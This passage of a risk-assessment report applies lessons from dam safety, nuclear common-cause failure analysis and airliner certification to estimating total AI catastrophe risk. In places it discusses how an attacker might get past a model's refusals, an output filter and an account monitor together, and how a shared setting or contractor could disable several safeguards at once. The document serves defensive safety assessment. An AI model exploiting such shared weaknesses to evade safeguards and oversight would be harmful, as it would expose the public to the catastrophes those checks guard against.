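The joint failure matters more for deaths than for probability. In the 50,000-year example, the Bureau of Reclamation supposes that liquefaction alone would kill 10 people, sliding alone 20, and both together 50. The stated probabilities give these results:

| What happens in the earthquake | Probability given the earthquake | Probability per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
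|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquefaction only | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1 in a million | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Sliding only | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 9 in a million | 20 | 0.00018 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 9 in a million | 50 | 0.00045 |
| Any failure | 0.95 | 19 in a million | | 0.00064 |

The joint failure accounts for 47% of the probability and 70% of the expected deaths. The bureau puts the share of expected deaths at about 80%, apparently because it swapped the probabilities of the two single failures. It assigns 9 in a million to liquefaction alone and 1 in a million to sliding alone, but sliding is more likely overall, so it must also be more likely to happen alone. The error doesn't affect the bureau's conclusion that the joint failure carries the most risk.

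Suppose two teams had worked separately, each studying one failure and multiplying its probability by the deaths it would cause alone. Their expected deaths per earthquake would add to 0.5 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, but the correct figure is 32. Adding the two failures' probabilities gives a total nearly 50% too high, while adding their expected deaths gives a total more than 25% too low.

The direction of the error depends on how many people die when both failures happen:

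| Deaths from liquefaction, sliding and both | Sum of the separate expected deaths | Correct expected deaths per earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 and 20: the same people are in danger each time | 28 | 19 |
| 10, 20 and 30: the failures flood different valleys | 23 | 23 |
| 10, 20 and 50: the joint failure is worse than the two separate ones combined | 23 | 32 |

The bureau advises engineers to multiply the corrected probability by the deaths in the first case and to leave the sum uncorrected in the second. When the death estimates differ a lot between modes, it advises assigning a separate figure to the joint failure, though it expects that skipping this step usually causes a fairly small error. The error is large in the bureau's own example, and Hill's scaled probabilities would make it even larger, because multiplying them by 10 and 20 deaths gives only 15.6 expected deaths per earthquake.

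If "catastrophe" meant at least 40 deaths, only the joint failure would qualify, with a probability of 9 in a million per year. A team that considered each failure by itself would report a probability of zero. The same gap appears in the example of an outbreak that coincides with a cyberattack on hospitals, but here the two failures are likely to coincide because they have the same cause.

### How much overlap to subtract

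An assessor who wants a ceiling below the plain sum needs a lower bound on the overlap, because subtracting more than the true overlap makes the ceiling too low. Suppose two pathways each have a probability of 1%, and the evidence puts their overlap between 0.1% and 0.8%, with a best guess of 0.4%. The ceiling is 2% − 0.1% = 1.9%. Subtracting the best guess would give 1.6%, which is too low if the overlap is 0.1%. If nothing is known about the overlap, its lower bound is zero and the ceiling is the plain sum.

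The same subtraction works if the 1% figures are upper bounds. Positive dependence also gives a lower bound on the overlap between two events, which is the product of their probabilities.

With three or more pathways, subtracting the overlap of every pair gives a lower bound on the total, as the first section explained. For the three failure modes in the first example, assuming full independence, it gives

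0.6 − 0.03 − 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.49,

which is below the correct 0.496.

The Hunter–Worsley bound avoids this by subtracting only some of the pairs. Draw a dot for each pathway and join the dots with lines until all of them are connected, without ever closing a loop. Mathematicians call the result a tree, and with n pathways it always has n − 1 lines. Then

P(A₁ or … or Aₙ) ≤ sum of the single probabilities − sum of the overlaps of the joined pairs.

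This is safe because at least one count of each outcome always remains. If an outcome falls under k pathways, the sum counts it k times. The bound subtracts it once for each line between two of those k dots, and there can be at most k − 1 such lines, since another would close a loop.

*Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) explains that every tree gives a valid ceiling, and that the tree with the largest total overlap gives the lowest one. For the three failure modes, the best tree joins sliding to each of the other two, which gives 0.6 − 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.51. The other two trees give 0.52 and 0.55. Even for a long list, the best tree is easy to find by starting with the pair that overlaps most and repeatedly adding the next largest overlap that doesn't close a loop.

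Engineers also use such bounds outside dam safety. *Bounds for the Probability of a Union* (Platz, 1982) applies them to fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to faults in its parts. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) applies the Hunter–Worsley bound to the risk over a robot's whole route. It also tests a simple chain linking each event to the next, which is quicker to set up but can give a higher upper bound.

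Ten pathways form 45 pairs, but a tree uses only nine of them, and an assessor can count any unknown overlap as zero. This takes far less work than estimating the 1,023 probabilities in the full formula, but the reduction in the ceiling may still be too small to justify the effort. Suppose a developer could show that thieves have at least a 1% chance of stealing a model's weights, and that after a theft each of two catastrophes is at least 10% likely, independently of the other. The overlap is then at least 0.01%, which lowers a 1% ceiling on the total to 0.99%. The developer would also need evidence for a minimum probability of each catastrophe, which is hard to get for something that has never happened. In most AI assessments, it is probably better not to subtract the overlap.

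### Failures with several interacting causes

The dam examples so far start from a complete list of failure modes, but real dams often fail in ways that such a list describes badly. DeNeale and colleagues, mostly from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviewed dam risk assessment for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which needs to know whether a failing dam could flood a nuclear plant. They concluded that complex interactions between physical, human and organisational factors have usually caused major dam failures. Baecher told ENR, a construction magazine, that it's "really unusual that a big system fails because of one thing."

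Many of the individual causes of dam failure are fairly common and harmless by themselves, such as a moderately high inflow, a full reservoir, a spillway gate out of service for maintenance or a missed alarm. DeNeale and colleagues think analysts could in principle list all the rare combinations of such events, but that doing so is seldom practical. In 2005, the upper reservoir at Taum Sauk in Missouri overflowed during pumping because a water-level sensor had come loose, the backup sensor was in the wrong place and nobody was watching the water.

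The conclusion that major failures "usually" involve interactions is an expert judgement based on the literature and case studies, not a count. The same review includes a table of eight historical studies that sort dam failures by principal mechanism. In these studies, overtopping or an inadequate spillway accounts for between 23% and 49% of failures. The two findings are compatible because a failure classified by how the water finally escaped can still have resulted from earlier interactions.

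The near-disaster at Oroville Dam in California shows how a list of possible failures can include a failure but omit its consequences. In February 2017, the concrete of the main spillway at the dam, the tallest in the United States, broke up at about a third of the previous record flow. Managers limited the flow through the damaged spillway, partly to protect the power plant, and the lake rose until water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time in nearly fifty years. The hillside below began to erode towards the emergency spillway's crest, although the flow was only about 3% of what that spillway was meant to carry. Officials ordered 188,000 people to leave. The dam held, but the repairs cost $1.1 billion.

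In 2014, a team reviewing the dam's failure modes considered damage to the main spillway but set it aside because erosion there would not reach the gates and release the reservoir. The team was right about the main spillway by itself, but the damage made it much more likely that managers would need the emergency spillway. In a memorandum after the incident, the Army Corps of Engineers noted that analysts who end a branch of their diagram at "no breach" typically don't ask how the event affects other failure modes. The Corps also thought it unlikely that analysts using its own methods would have foreseen everything that happened.

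Engineers can solve part of this problem by defining failure modes more broadly. The mode "water overtops the dam, for whatever reason" includes a moderate flood that overtops the dam because a gate is stuck, which the mode "an extreme flood overtops the dam" would omit. An AI developer could likewise define a pathway by the catastrophe at its end, such as mass deaths from an engineered virus, and count every route to it. Broad definitions make a list easier to complete, but they make each probability harder to estimate, because the estimate has to cover combinations of events that nobody has worked out in detail.

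## Nuclear reactors: safeguards that fail together

A serious nuclear reactor accident usually requires several safeguards to fail, so engineers multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities. If one cause can disable all of them, the true probability may be a thousand times the product. A shared cause leads to the opposite error when one earthquake can break a dam in several ways, because adding the probabilities of those failures gives too high a total.

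The union bound allows any dependence between pathways, but it takes each pathway's probability as given, so it doesn't protect against this error. Many AI pathways also have several barriers. For example, an attacker may have to get past the model's refusals, a filter on its answers and a monitor for suspicious accounts. An assessor who multiplies the three failure rates may get a figure that is much too low, and a sum that includes that figure is no longer a ceiling.

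### When a tenth of failures are shared

Suppose an attack succeeds only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million.

Reliability engineers often use the *beta-factor model* to allow for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all the safeguards at once, and that the rest occur independently. If each safeguard fails with probability p, then

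P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

If a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared, the probability that all three fail is 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand. Almost all of that comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the probability at about one in a thousand, although the figure calculated by assuming independence would fall to one in 100 million.

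As in the cyberattack models, multiplication works if each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. In this example, the first safeguard fails 1% of the time. Once it has failed, the second fails about 11% of the time, and once both have failed, the third fails about 93% of the time. The product is one in a thousand. Testing each safeguard by itself would show only its 1% failure rate.

Even rare shared causes matter, because the shared part alone is one in a million when β is one in 10,000. To claim a risk of one in a million, a developer therefore has to show that fewer than one failure in 10,000 is shared. Few developers could have enough test data to show that.

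Now suppose there are four such pathways, that someone attempts each of them, and that the same cause disables the safeguards on all four:

| Method | Each pathway | Sum of four | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards treated as independent | 1 in a million | 4 in a million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Shared cause included | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The sum is four times too high when each pathway's probability is correct, but 250 times too low when each is calculated as if the safeguards failed independently. An assessor with limited time should therefore check the multiplication within each pathway before trying to measure the overlap between pathways.

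### A midpoint between two limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Reactor Safety Study was a pioneering attempt to calculate the probability and consequences of reactor accidents. To do this, the NRC had to estimate the effect of shared causes of failure. Its *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) and the appendix that follows it give the data and method. Analysts looked for combinations of components that one cause could disable, then set two limits on the probability that all the components in a combination would fail.

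The upper limit on the probability of all the components failing together was the failure probability of the most reliable one, because they can't all fail more often than it does. The lower limit was the product of all the failure probabilities, which assumes the components fail independently. Where the analysts had no better information, they used the geometric mean of the two limits, which is the square root of their product.

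In one example, a system fails if technicians miscalibrate both sets of amplifiers. Each set has a 1 in 1,000 chance of unsafe miscalibration, so the chance that the system fails lies between 1 in a million, if the errors are independent, and 1 in 1,000, if they always occur together. The analysts saw neither strong dependence nor strong independence, so they used the geometric mean of these limits, about 3 in 100,000.

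The probability that all the safeguards fail together cannot exceed the upper limit, however their failures depend on one another. For the three AI safeguards above, the upper limit is 1%, which is ten times the correct figure but errs on the side of caution. The midpoint can underestimate the risk. For the same safeguards it is one in 10,000, a tenth of the correct figure. If the developer adds a fourth safeguard with the same weakness, the lower limit falls, which brings the midpoint down to one in 100,000.

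A geometric midpoint is also a poor figure to use in a sum, because sums should use averages. The NRC's analysts treated the midpoint as the median of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If 90% of the amplifier distribution lay between the two limits, its median would be about 3 in 100,000 but its average would be about 29 in 100,000, so using the median would make the total too low.

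The NRC argued that shared causes often made little difference to its results, because analysts needed each system's failure probability only to within a factor of 10 or 100, and many systems already had single faults that could disable them. This is a fair defence for systems with such faults, but not where safety depends on several safeguards not failing together.

### What the Lewis review objected to

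In 1977 the NRC appointed a group, chaired by Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the study's general method sound but the midpoint procedure unacceptable. Their main example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which operators insert to stop the nuclear reaction, would fail.

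The published figures imply that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. Three independent failures would then have a probability of one in a trillion. The study's upper limit assumes that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which gives one in a million. The geometric midpoint of these two limits is one in a billion, while their ordinary average is about one in two million, 500 times as high.

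Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower limit absurdly low and saw no reason to think the upper limit was as far above the truth as the lower limit was below it. Using a midpoint lets an implausibly low limit pull the estimate down.

They preferred a later analysis based on the record of whole shutdown systems. In 659 reactor-years of experience, NRC staff had found one such system that didn't work, during a test of an American-designed reactor in Germany. That is about 0.0015 failures per reactor-year. If operators test the system every month, a fault lasts about two weeks on average before they find it, so the chance that the system is out of order when needed is

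0.0015 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006.

This was four to five times the study's estimate, though one failure is weak evidence for a rate. Data on the whole system still include any shared causes of rod failure, so nobody has to guess how strongly the rods' failures are linked. An AI developer could similarly test its safeguards together by counting how often attackers get past all of them, but it would need many attempts to support a very low estimate.

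Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to give limits instead of a single number where data are scarce, and to carry the uncertainty through to the final result. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. Its treatment of shared causes might make them too low, while its failure to credit operators who improvise during an accident might make them too high. They were confident only that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry, later disagreed. EPRI concluded that the study had perhaps understated the uncertainty, but not necessarily greatly.

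### Counting shared failures

The NRC and EPRI later developed a common procedure, which Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1988) set out in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*. In a companion volume, the NRC reserves the term "common cause failure" for dependent failures whose causes analysts have not modelled explicitly. If analysts know that a flood would disable two pumps, they can add the flood to the model. They use a statistical factor to account for shared causes they have not modelled.

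American analysts now mostly get such factors from records of past failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe the usual *alpha factor*. For a group of m similar components,

αₖ = (failure events that disabled exactly k components) ÷ (all failure events in the group).

If a pair of pumps has 98 failures of one pump and two events that disable both, α₂ is 2%. This is close to the general average for pairs, but α₂ varies widely between causes. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, report about 22% for extreme environmental stress, such as debris that blocks the water intakes. They would rather model the debris as an event that causes the pump failures, because such failures don't occur at random times. An assessor who applied the average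 of 2% during such an event would greatly underestimate the chance of losing both pumps.

It isn't always clear which cause to record. In an example from Wishart and colleagues, a steam leak made a room humid, and a pump failed because maintenance staff had not properly sealed a cabinet, which let the humidity reach the controls. The NRC's database allows only one cause per event, so a reader may see an environmental cause and miss the maintenance error, which the same staff could have repeated on the backup pump.

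As common-cause failures have become rarer, their probability has become harder to estimate. The database contains 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001, including 25 in which the whole group failed, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, including two such failures. Ma and colleagues warn that there may soon be too few events for the current method. Dividing the events by cause leaves even fewer for each estimate. In about a quarter of the cause-based estimates, the upper end of the uncertainty range is more than 20 times the median, and Wishart and colleagues would treat these values as undetermined. AI developers have even less history to rely on, because their safeguards are newer and change more often.

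Digital control systems raise a problem closer to those of AI. Ma and colleagues distinguish between redundant copies of software failing together and a single digital fault disabling many different components. They recommend modelling the second explicitly, as a dependency in the system's design, because a factor based on similar pieces of hardware would not describe it. A filter and a monitor that rely on the same AI model have this kind of dependency, which a developer can find by reading the design instead of waiting for failures.

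### Partial dependence in earthquakes

Seismic analysts often assume that component failures are either completely dependent or independent, so that they don't have to estimate the degree of dependence. They group similar components into a family and assume that they all fail whenever the weakest one does. They treat different families as independent.

Assuming that components fail together is cautious for backups, but not when a plant needs every component to work. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026) find in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* that using only the weakest component can understate the risk when several have similar strengths, since any of them might fail first. They apply the Reed–McCann method, which divides the uncertainty in each component's strength into a part it shares with other components and a part specific to it.

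Their test case is a pair of identical water tanks, either of which would be enough. Each has a 50% chance of failing when the ground acceleration reaches 0.7 g, or 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. Their inputs imply that about a third of the total variance in each tank's strength is common to both. At 0.7 g this gives the following probabilities:

| Dependence between the tanks | Both fail | At least one fails |
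|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 75% |
| Partial, with the stated inputs | 31% | 69% |
| Complete | 50% | 50% |

Dependence between the two tanks' failures raises the chance that both fail and lowers the chance that at least one does. Assuming complete dependence is therefore the cautious choice if the tanks are backups for each other, but assuming independence is more cautious if the plant needs both. Someone assessing AI risk may need to assume complete dependence between safeguards within a pathway, because they work like backups, and independence between pathways, because any one of them could lead to catastrophe.

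### Two reactors on one site

Regulators used to judge nuclear risk one reactor at a time, much as AI developers judge one threat at a time. People who live near a site with two reactors are exposed to both. Fleming (2011) therefore argues in *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* that safety limits should apply to the whole site, and that assessments should include accidents that damage more than one reactor. His main evidence is a 1983 study of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, done when its owner still planned two reactors.

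The study estimated how often the fuel in a reactor's core would suffer serious damage:

| Event | Expected number in 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| Damage to one particular core, with or without damage to the other | 23 |
| Damage to exactly one of the two cores | 40 |
| Damage to both cores | 3.2 |
| Damage to at least one core | 43 |
| Sum of the two single-reactor figures | 46 |

The sum counts each joint accident twice, once for each reactor. Subtracting the extra count gives 46 − 3.2 ≈ 43. Fleming calls the site total significantly less than double the single-reactor figure, but the difference is only about 7%. The sum works very well as an upper limit on how often an accident happens.

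If the two reactors were independent, we could multiply their separate probabilities, and the chance of damage to both in the same year would be 0.00023², or about one in 19 million. The study's figure is roughly 600 times as high. The analysts hadn't expected joint accidents to matter much, because each reactor had its own emergency diesel generators and service water pumps. But an earthquake or a loss of outside power would affect both reactors, and such events were also the main source of risk to each reactor by itself.

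Earthquakes account for almost nine tenths of the joint accidents, partly because the team assumed that an earthquake that breaks one component breaks all similar components at both reactors. For the diesel generators, the team had data on how they performed after a loss of outside power. It found eight relevant common-cause events, judged that one would have disabled all four generators, and assigned the other seven to the two generators at a single reactor. Without that distinction, the team could have counted every shared diesel failure as a threat to both reactors.

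Counting accidents doesn't measure their harm. In one type of accident, damage to both cores instead of one doubled the release of radioactive material but made at least one early death about five times as likely. Many people who would get a dose just below the lethal threshold from one reactor would get more than that from two. Adding separate estimates of expected deaths would therefore have given too low a total, as with the two dam failures that kill more people together. Fleming warns against relying on the exact figures, partly because the model of joint accidents was simplified. The owner completed only one reactor, so the two-reactor results never described an operating site.

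Interest in joint accidents grew after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and the NRC has since studied another two-reactor site. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, report 12.5 core-damage accidents per 100,000 years for each reactor and 1.3 involving both. Adding the two reactors' rates gives 25, about 5% more than the site total of 23.7. Assuming independence would again make the joint figure hundreds of times too low. Earthquakes cause 53% of the joint accidents, and failures of the service water system cause another 25%.

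The NRC team assumed that strong earthquakes affect similar parts of both reactors equally. It considered this cautious, which is true for the joint accidents but not for the site total, because subtracting too much overlap makes the total too low, as with the dams. If the joint figure were really 0.8, the site total would be 24.2 instead of 23.7.

### Shared settings and shared contractors

AI safeguards can fail together from a cause unrelated to the threats they guard against. For example, one setting turned off both the bioweapon filters on Anthropic's contractor traffic and the filters' records. The filters stop misuse, and the records help staff notice what the filters miss. Suppose each has a 2% chance of being off. If they are independent, the chance that both are off is 0.04%. If one setting controls both, the chance is 2%, which is fifty times as high.

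A testing contractor could create a similar link between developers. Imagine that two companies hire the same firm to measure how well their models can hack, and that the firm has a 2% chance in a year of leaving its test network connected to the internet by mistake. If that happens, each company's model has a 50% chance of breaking into a real system, independently of the other. The results are:

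- Each company faces a 1% risk, so the two figures add to 2%.
- The chance of at least one break-in is 2% × 75% = 1.5%.
- The chance that both models break in is 2% × 25% = 0.5%, compared with 0.01% if the companies' risks were independent.

The sum is still an upper bound, unless both companies assume that the contractor's network is secure and report a probability of zero. The danger would be the same even if their models were completely different, because the fault is in the network.

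Cooper and Kuritzky describe how the NRC team searched for such links before calculating anything. The search covered eight categories, including shared equipment, identical components, physical proximity, common staff or procedures, and accidents that spread from one reactor to the other. An AI developer could do a similar search by listing the model, software, settings, staff and contractors behind each safeguard and looking for anything that appears more than once.

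This kind of search finds links but doesn't measure their strength. The NRC team had little evidence on how often a shared failure at one reactor would extend to the other, so it used deliberately high generic values, 20% for most such failures and 100% for some. A developer could also use high values until it has data. If it assumed that the three safeguards in the first example shared 20% of their failures, the chance that all three fail would be about 0.2%. If it couldn't justify any value below 100%, it would have to put that chance at 1%, the same as for a single safeguard.

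## Airliners: a hundred small risks and failures that combine

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of each kind of accident and then work out a total. In the 1960s, the British officials who certified Concorde instead started with a total they could accept and worked out how unlikely each failure would have to be. They arrived at one in a billion per flight hour, a figure the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses for failures that could destroy an airliner. The figure limits the total risk only if there are no more such failures than the officials guessed, and if failures that seem tolerable one at a time don't combine into a catastrophe.

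### A hundred times one in a billion

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers under regulation 25.1309, sets out the British reasoning in an appendix. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so system failures should cause fewer than one in ten million hours. The officials then assumed that no more than a hundred different system failures could be catastrophic, and divided by a hundred. In the other direction, the calculation is a union bound:

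100 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

The FAA calls each item on such a list a *failure condition* and classifies it by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
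| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA defines the hourly figure as the number of times a condition is expected to occur over the life of all aircraft of one type, divided by the total hours they fly. Because these figures are expected counts per hour, those for different conditions can be added.

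Risks that are negligible individually may not be negligible when a hundred of them are combined. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies for 50,000 hours, for a total of 50 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.05 times on average, so the manufacturer could reasonably expect never to see it. A hundred such conditions would cause five catastrophes on average.

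The least secure premise is the number of conditions. The British officials assumed a number because they found analysing every hazard together "onerous and somewhat impractical". The guidance limits the probability of each catastrophic condition but not how many there can be. If there were three hundred conditions at the limit, the total would be three in ten million, three times the intended figure. The FAA also accepts a calculated result of up to three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion. Three hundred conditions at that level would add up to nine in ten million, nearly the rate the British had started from for severe accidents of every kind.

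However, the sum is an upper bound, and many conditions may be far below their limit. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed using both these figures and engineering judgement have been acceptably safe in service. That record is much better evidence than the multiplication by a hundred, and AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophic risks.

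The total also leaves out some causes on purpose. The guidance doesn't count sabotage among the outside events that manufacturers consider, and the FAA doesn't think anyone can yet calculate the probability of crew errors. An AI developer that copied the method would need separate terms for both, since deliberate misuse is one of the main threats it has to assess.

### Failures that spread and failures that hide

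Manufacturers normally have to design an aircraft to survive the failure of any one part, even if the chance of that failure is below the one-in-a-billion limit. The limit therefore applies mostly to combinations of failures. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Reactor analysts estimate what share of failures have a common cause, but an aircraft manufacturer can't multiply two failure probabilities until it has argued that neither failure causes the other and that nothing causes both.

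Failures can also combine across systems. The FAA warns that failure conditions classed as minor or major may be catastrophic when they occur together. They may have a common cause or *cascade*, meaning that one failure sets off others. The FAA's examples of causes include leaking fluid, a small fire, a lost power supply and a faulty sensor that feeds several systems.

A *latent* failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as a backup that has stopped working while the main system still runs. Suppose the backup is out of order on one flight in 1,000, and the main system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each hour. Averaged over all flights, the chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour, which meets the limit. But an aircraft with a dead backup faces a risk of one in a million per hour, a thousand times the limit, until someone finds the fault.

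The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the rules to address this problem. The FAA acknowledged that the old rules allowed it to certify an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such pairs where practical. For any that remain, the latent failure must have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and once it has happened, the risk of catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The one-in-a-billion limit still applies.

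In a worked example in the guidance, seven combinations of failures lead to the same catastrophe. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per hour on a flight of two and a half hours. That total is within the limit, but three of the seven combinations break the new rules. In one, the probability that the latent failure is present is too high, at 4 in 1,000. The other two share a latent failure, and once it has occurred, the further failures that would cause the catastrophe are too likely.

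The extra limits matter because an average that relies on inspections can be badly wrong if the inspections don't happen. If the dead backup in the example above went unnoticed on every flight, the probability of losing both systems would be a thousand times higher.

AI safeguards can fail in the same way. Anthropic's filters, for example, were off for its contractors for almost a year. One way to satisfy the FAA is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1,000. If a filter went off unnoticed once every ten years on average, its developer would have to check it every three or four days to meet that limit.

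The FAA had first proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to nearly every significant latent failure. Garmin objected that this would include failures that were dangerous only in combination with three or four others, and the FAA moved the wider limit into its guidance as one acceptable method. The revision also addressed a problem of coverage. Earlier rules had set separate standards for systems such as flight controls and engines, although modern aircraft connect these systems closely. The FAA put most systems under the same criteria to reduce the chance that a hazard would fall between the rules.

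### How Boeing assessed one function of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both aircraft had MCAS, a function that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On both flights, one of the aircraft's two sensors gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

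Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and had classed this hazard as major. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the assessment. In a flight simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, as MCAS would move it. The pilots could feel heavier controls, see a wheel turning beside them and notice the nose dropping. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and correct it at once.

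A false sensor reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. Boeing simulated none of these effects. It told the NTSB that it had tested how pilots respond to unintended MCAS activation regardless of the cause. But the cause determines which other alerts pilots face, so a test without those alerts represents only causes that produce none. Boeing needed the chance that pilots would cope with everything the faulty sensor set off, but its assessment relied on the chance that they would cope with the stabiliser movement alone.

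On the flight before the first crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the automatic stabiliser control and landed. The fault was therefore survivable, but the crews on that flight and the two that crashed all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, and noted that training, design and experience also affect how crews react. Its report is strong evidence of a gap in Boeing's assessment, but not a full explanation of the crashes.

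The class mattered a great deal, because a major condition may occur ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. At the limit of 1 in 100,000 flight hours, a fault that crews failed to survive 1% of the time would cause one catastrophe in ten million hours. That would equal the intended total for all hundred catastrophic conditions. Since the fault was in the major class, it would have contributed nothing to their sum. (These figures show what the limit would allow, not how often the sensors failed.)

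According to the NTSB, the FAA guidance that applied to Boeing at the time already described a safe design as one that accounts for combinations of failures. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a fault if they are relying on pilots to respond quickly and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots' responses, and systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

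### Two events of 600 deaths each

Even if assessors have studied every individual event, their list can omit a combination of events, such as an outbreak that coincides with a cyberattack on hospitals. A numerical example shows how a developer could still set an upper limit on the total risk.

Suppose an AI developer defines a catastrophe as a linked series of events that kills at least 1,000 people within a year. One team studies chemical weapons and finds a 0.5% chance of an attack that would kill 600 people. Another team finds a 0.4% chance of a cyberattack that would cut off power in a heatwave, also killing 600. Neither event reaches the threshold, so both teams correctly report a catastrophe probability of zero.

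But the same group might carry out both attacks with the same AI system. If a quarter of chemical attackers would also attack the power supply, the chance of both is 0.5% × 25% = 0.125%. Together the attacks would kill 1,200 people, so the total catastrophe probability is 0.125%, although the two reported figures add up to zero. If the attacks were independent, the chance of both would be 0.002%, about a sixtieth as high.

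The developer can add the pair to its list as a pathway of its own, but then it needs a probability for both attacks, which neither team has estimated. It can still set a ceiling in several ways:

| Method | Ceiling on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Add the teams' catastrophe probabilities | 0%, which is too low |
| Take the less likely event, since both have to happen | 0.4% |
| Divide the expected deaths by 1,000 | 0.54% |
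| Add the probabilities of all events that kill at least 500 | 0.9% |

The third row uses Markov's inequality. The two events have expected deaths of 3 and 2.4, for a total of 5.4, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.54%. The developer can therefore get a valid ceiling from separate teams if each team reports expected deaths, including deaths in events below the threshold.

The last row works because two events can't kill 1,000 people between them unless at least one kills 500. For combinations of up to three events, the teams would have to report every event that kills at least 334. A lower reporting threshold gives a loose ceiling, but each team can apply it without knowing about the other threats.

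Both methods assume that the deaths simply add. If the power cut also closed the hospitals that were treating the chemical casualties, the two attacks might kill 3,000 people. Expected deaths would then be 7.65 instead of 5.4, and the teams' separate figures wouldn't include the difference. Two events that kill 400 each but 1,100 together wouldn't even reach the lower reporting threshold. Someone therefore has to look for pairs in which one event makes the other deadlier.

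### Which combinations to check

Ten threats form 45 pairs and 120 triples. A hundred failure conditions would form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so even a large team has to choose which to examine. The FAA directs manufacturers to the combinations most likely to matter. Manufacturers compare each function with others in the same system and with related functions in other systems. They also look for links created by location, by outside events such as fire or lightning, and by design or maintenance errors that could affect several systems.

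For AI threats, the pairs most worth checking are probably those in which:

- one event makes the other more likely, as when a theft of the model's weights leads to a weapons attack
- one cause could produce both, such as a method that gets past the refusals on every dangerous subject
- both would need the same emergency services, or one would disable the people or systems that limit the other.

Starting from the causes may be quicker than starting from the pairs. If a developer can name six weaknesses that several threats share, it can ask what else would go wrong at the same time as each one, which makes six questions instead of 165. An assessor who had started from the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX and listed everything connected to it would have found the stabiliser movement and the alerts together, both of which were easier to miss when starting from MCAS.

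Severity can shorten the list further. Suppose that, for six of the ten threats, events below the 1,000-death threshold could kill up to 600 people, and for the other four, up to 100. If deaths simply add, only the 15 pairs among the first six can reach the threshold. Triples need no separate check, because a triple with at most one of the first six kills no more than 800 people, and any other triple already contains one of the 15 pairs. Pairs in which one event makes the other deadlier have to stay on the list even if their separate deaths add up to less than 1,000.

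The developer can also calculate an upper limit on the total risk from all 15 pairs before examining any of them. Suppose each of the six events has a 0.5% probability. The expected number of events is then 0.03. A catastrophe needs at least two events, so its probability is at most half of 0.03, or 1.5%. If every pair were independent, the probabilities of the 15 pairs would add up to less than 0.04%. The upper limit doesn't assume independence and is about forty times as high, so a developer that wants to use the lower figure has good reason to check the pairs with likely common causes first.

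## Tables of extinction risk: parts judged separately from the whole

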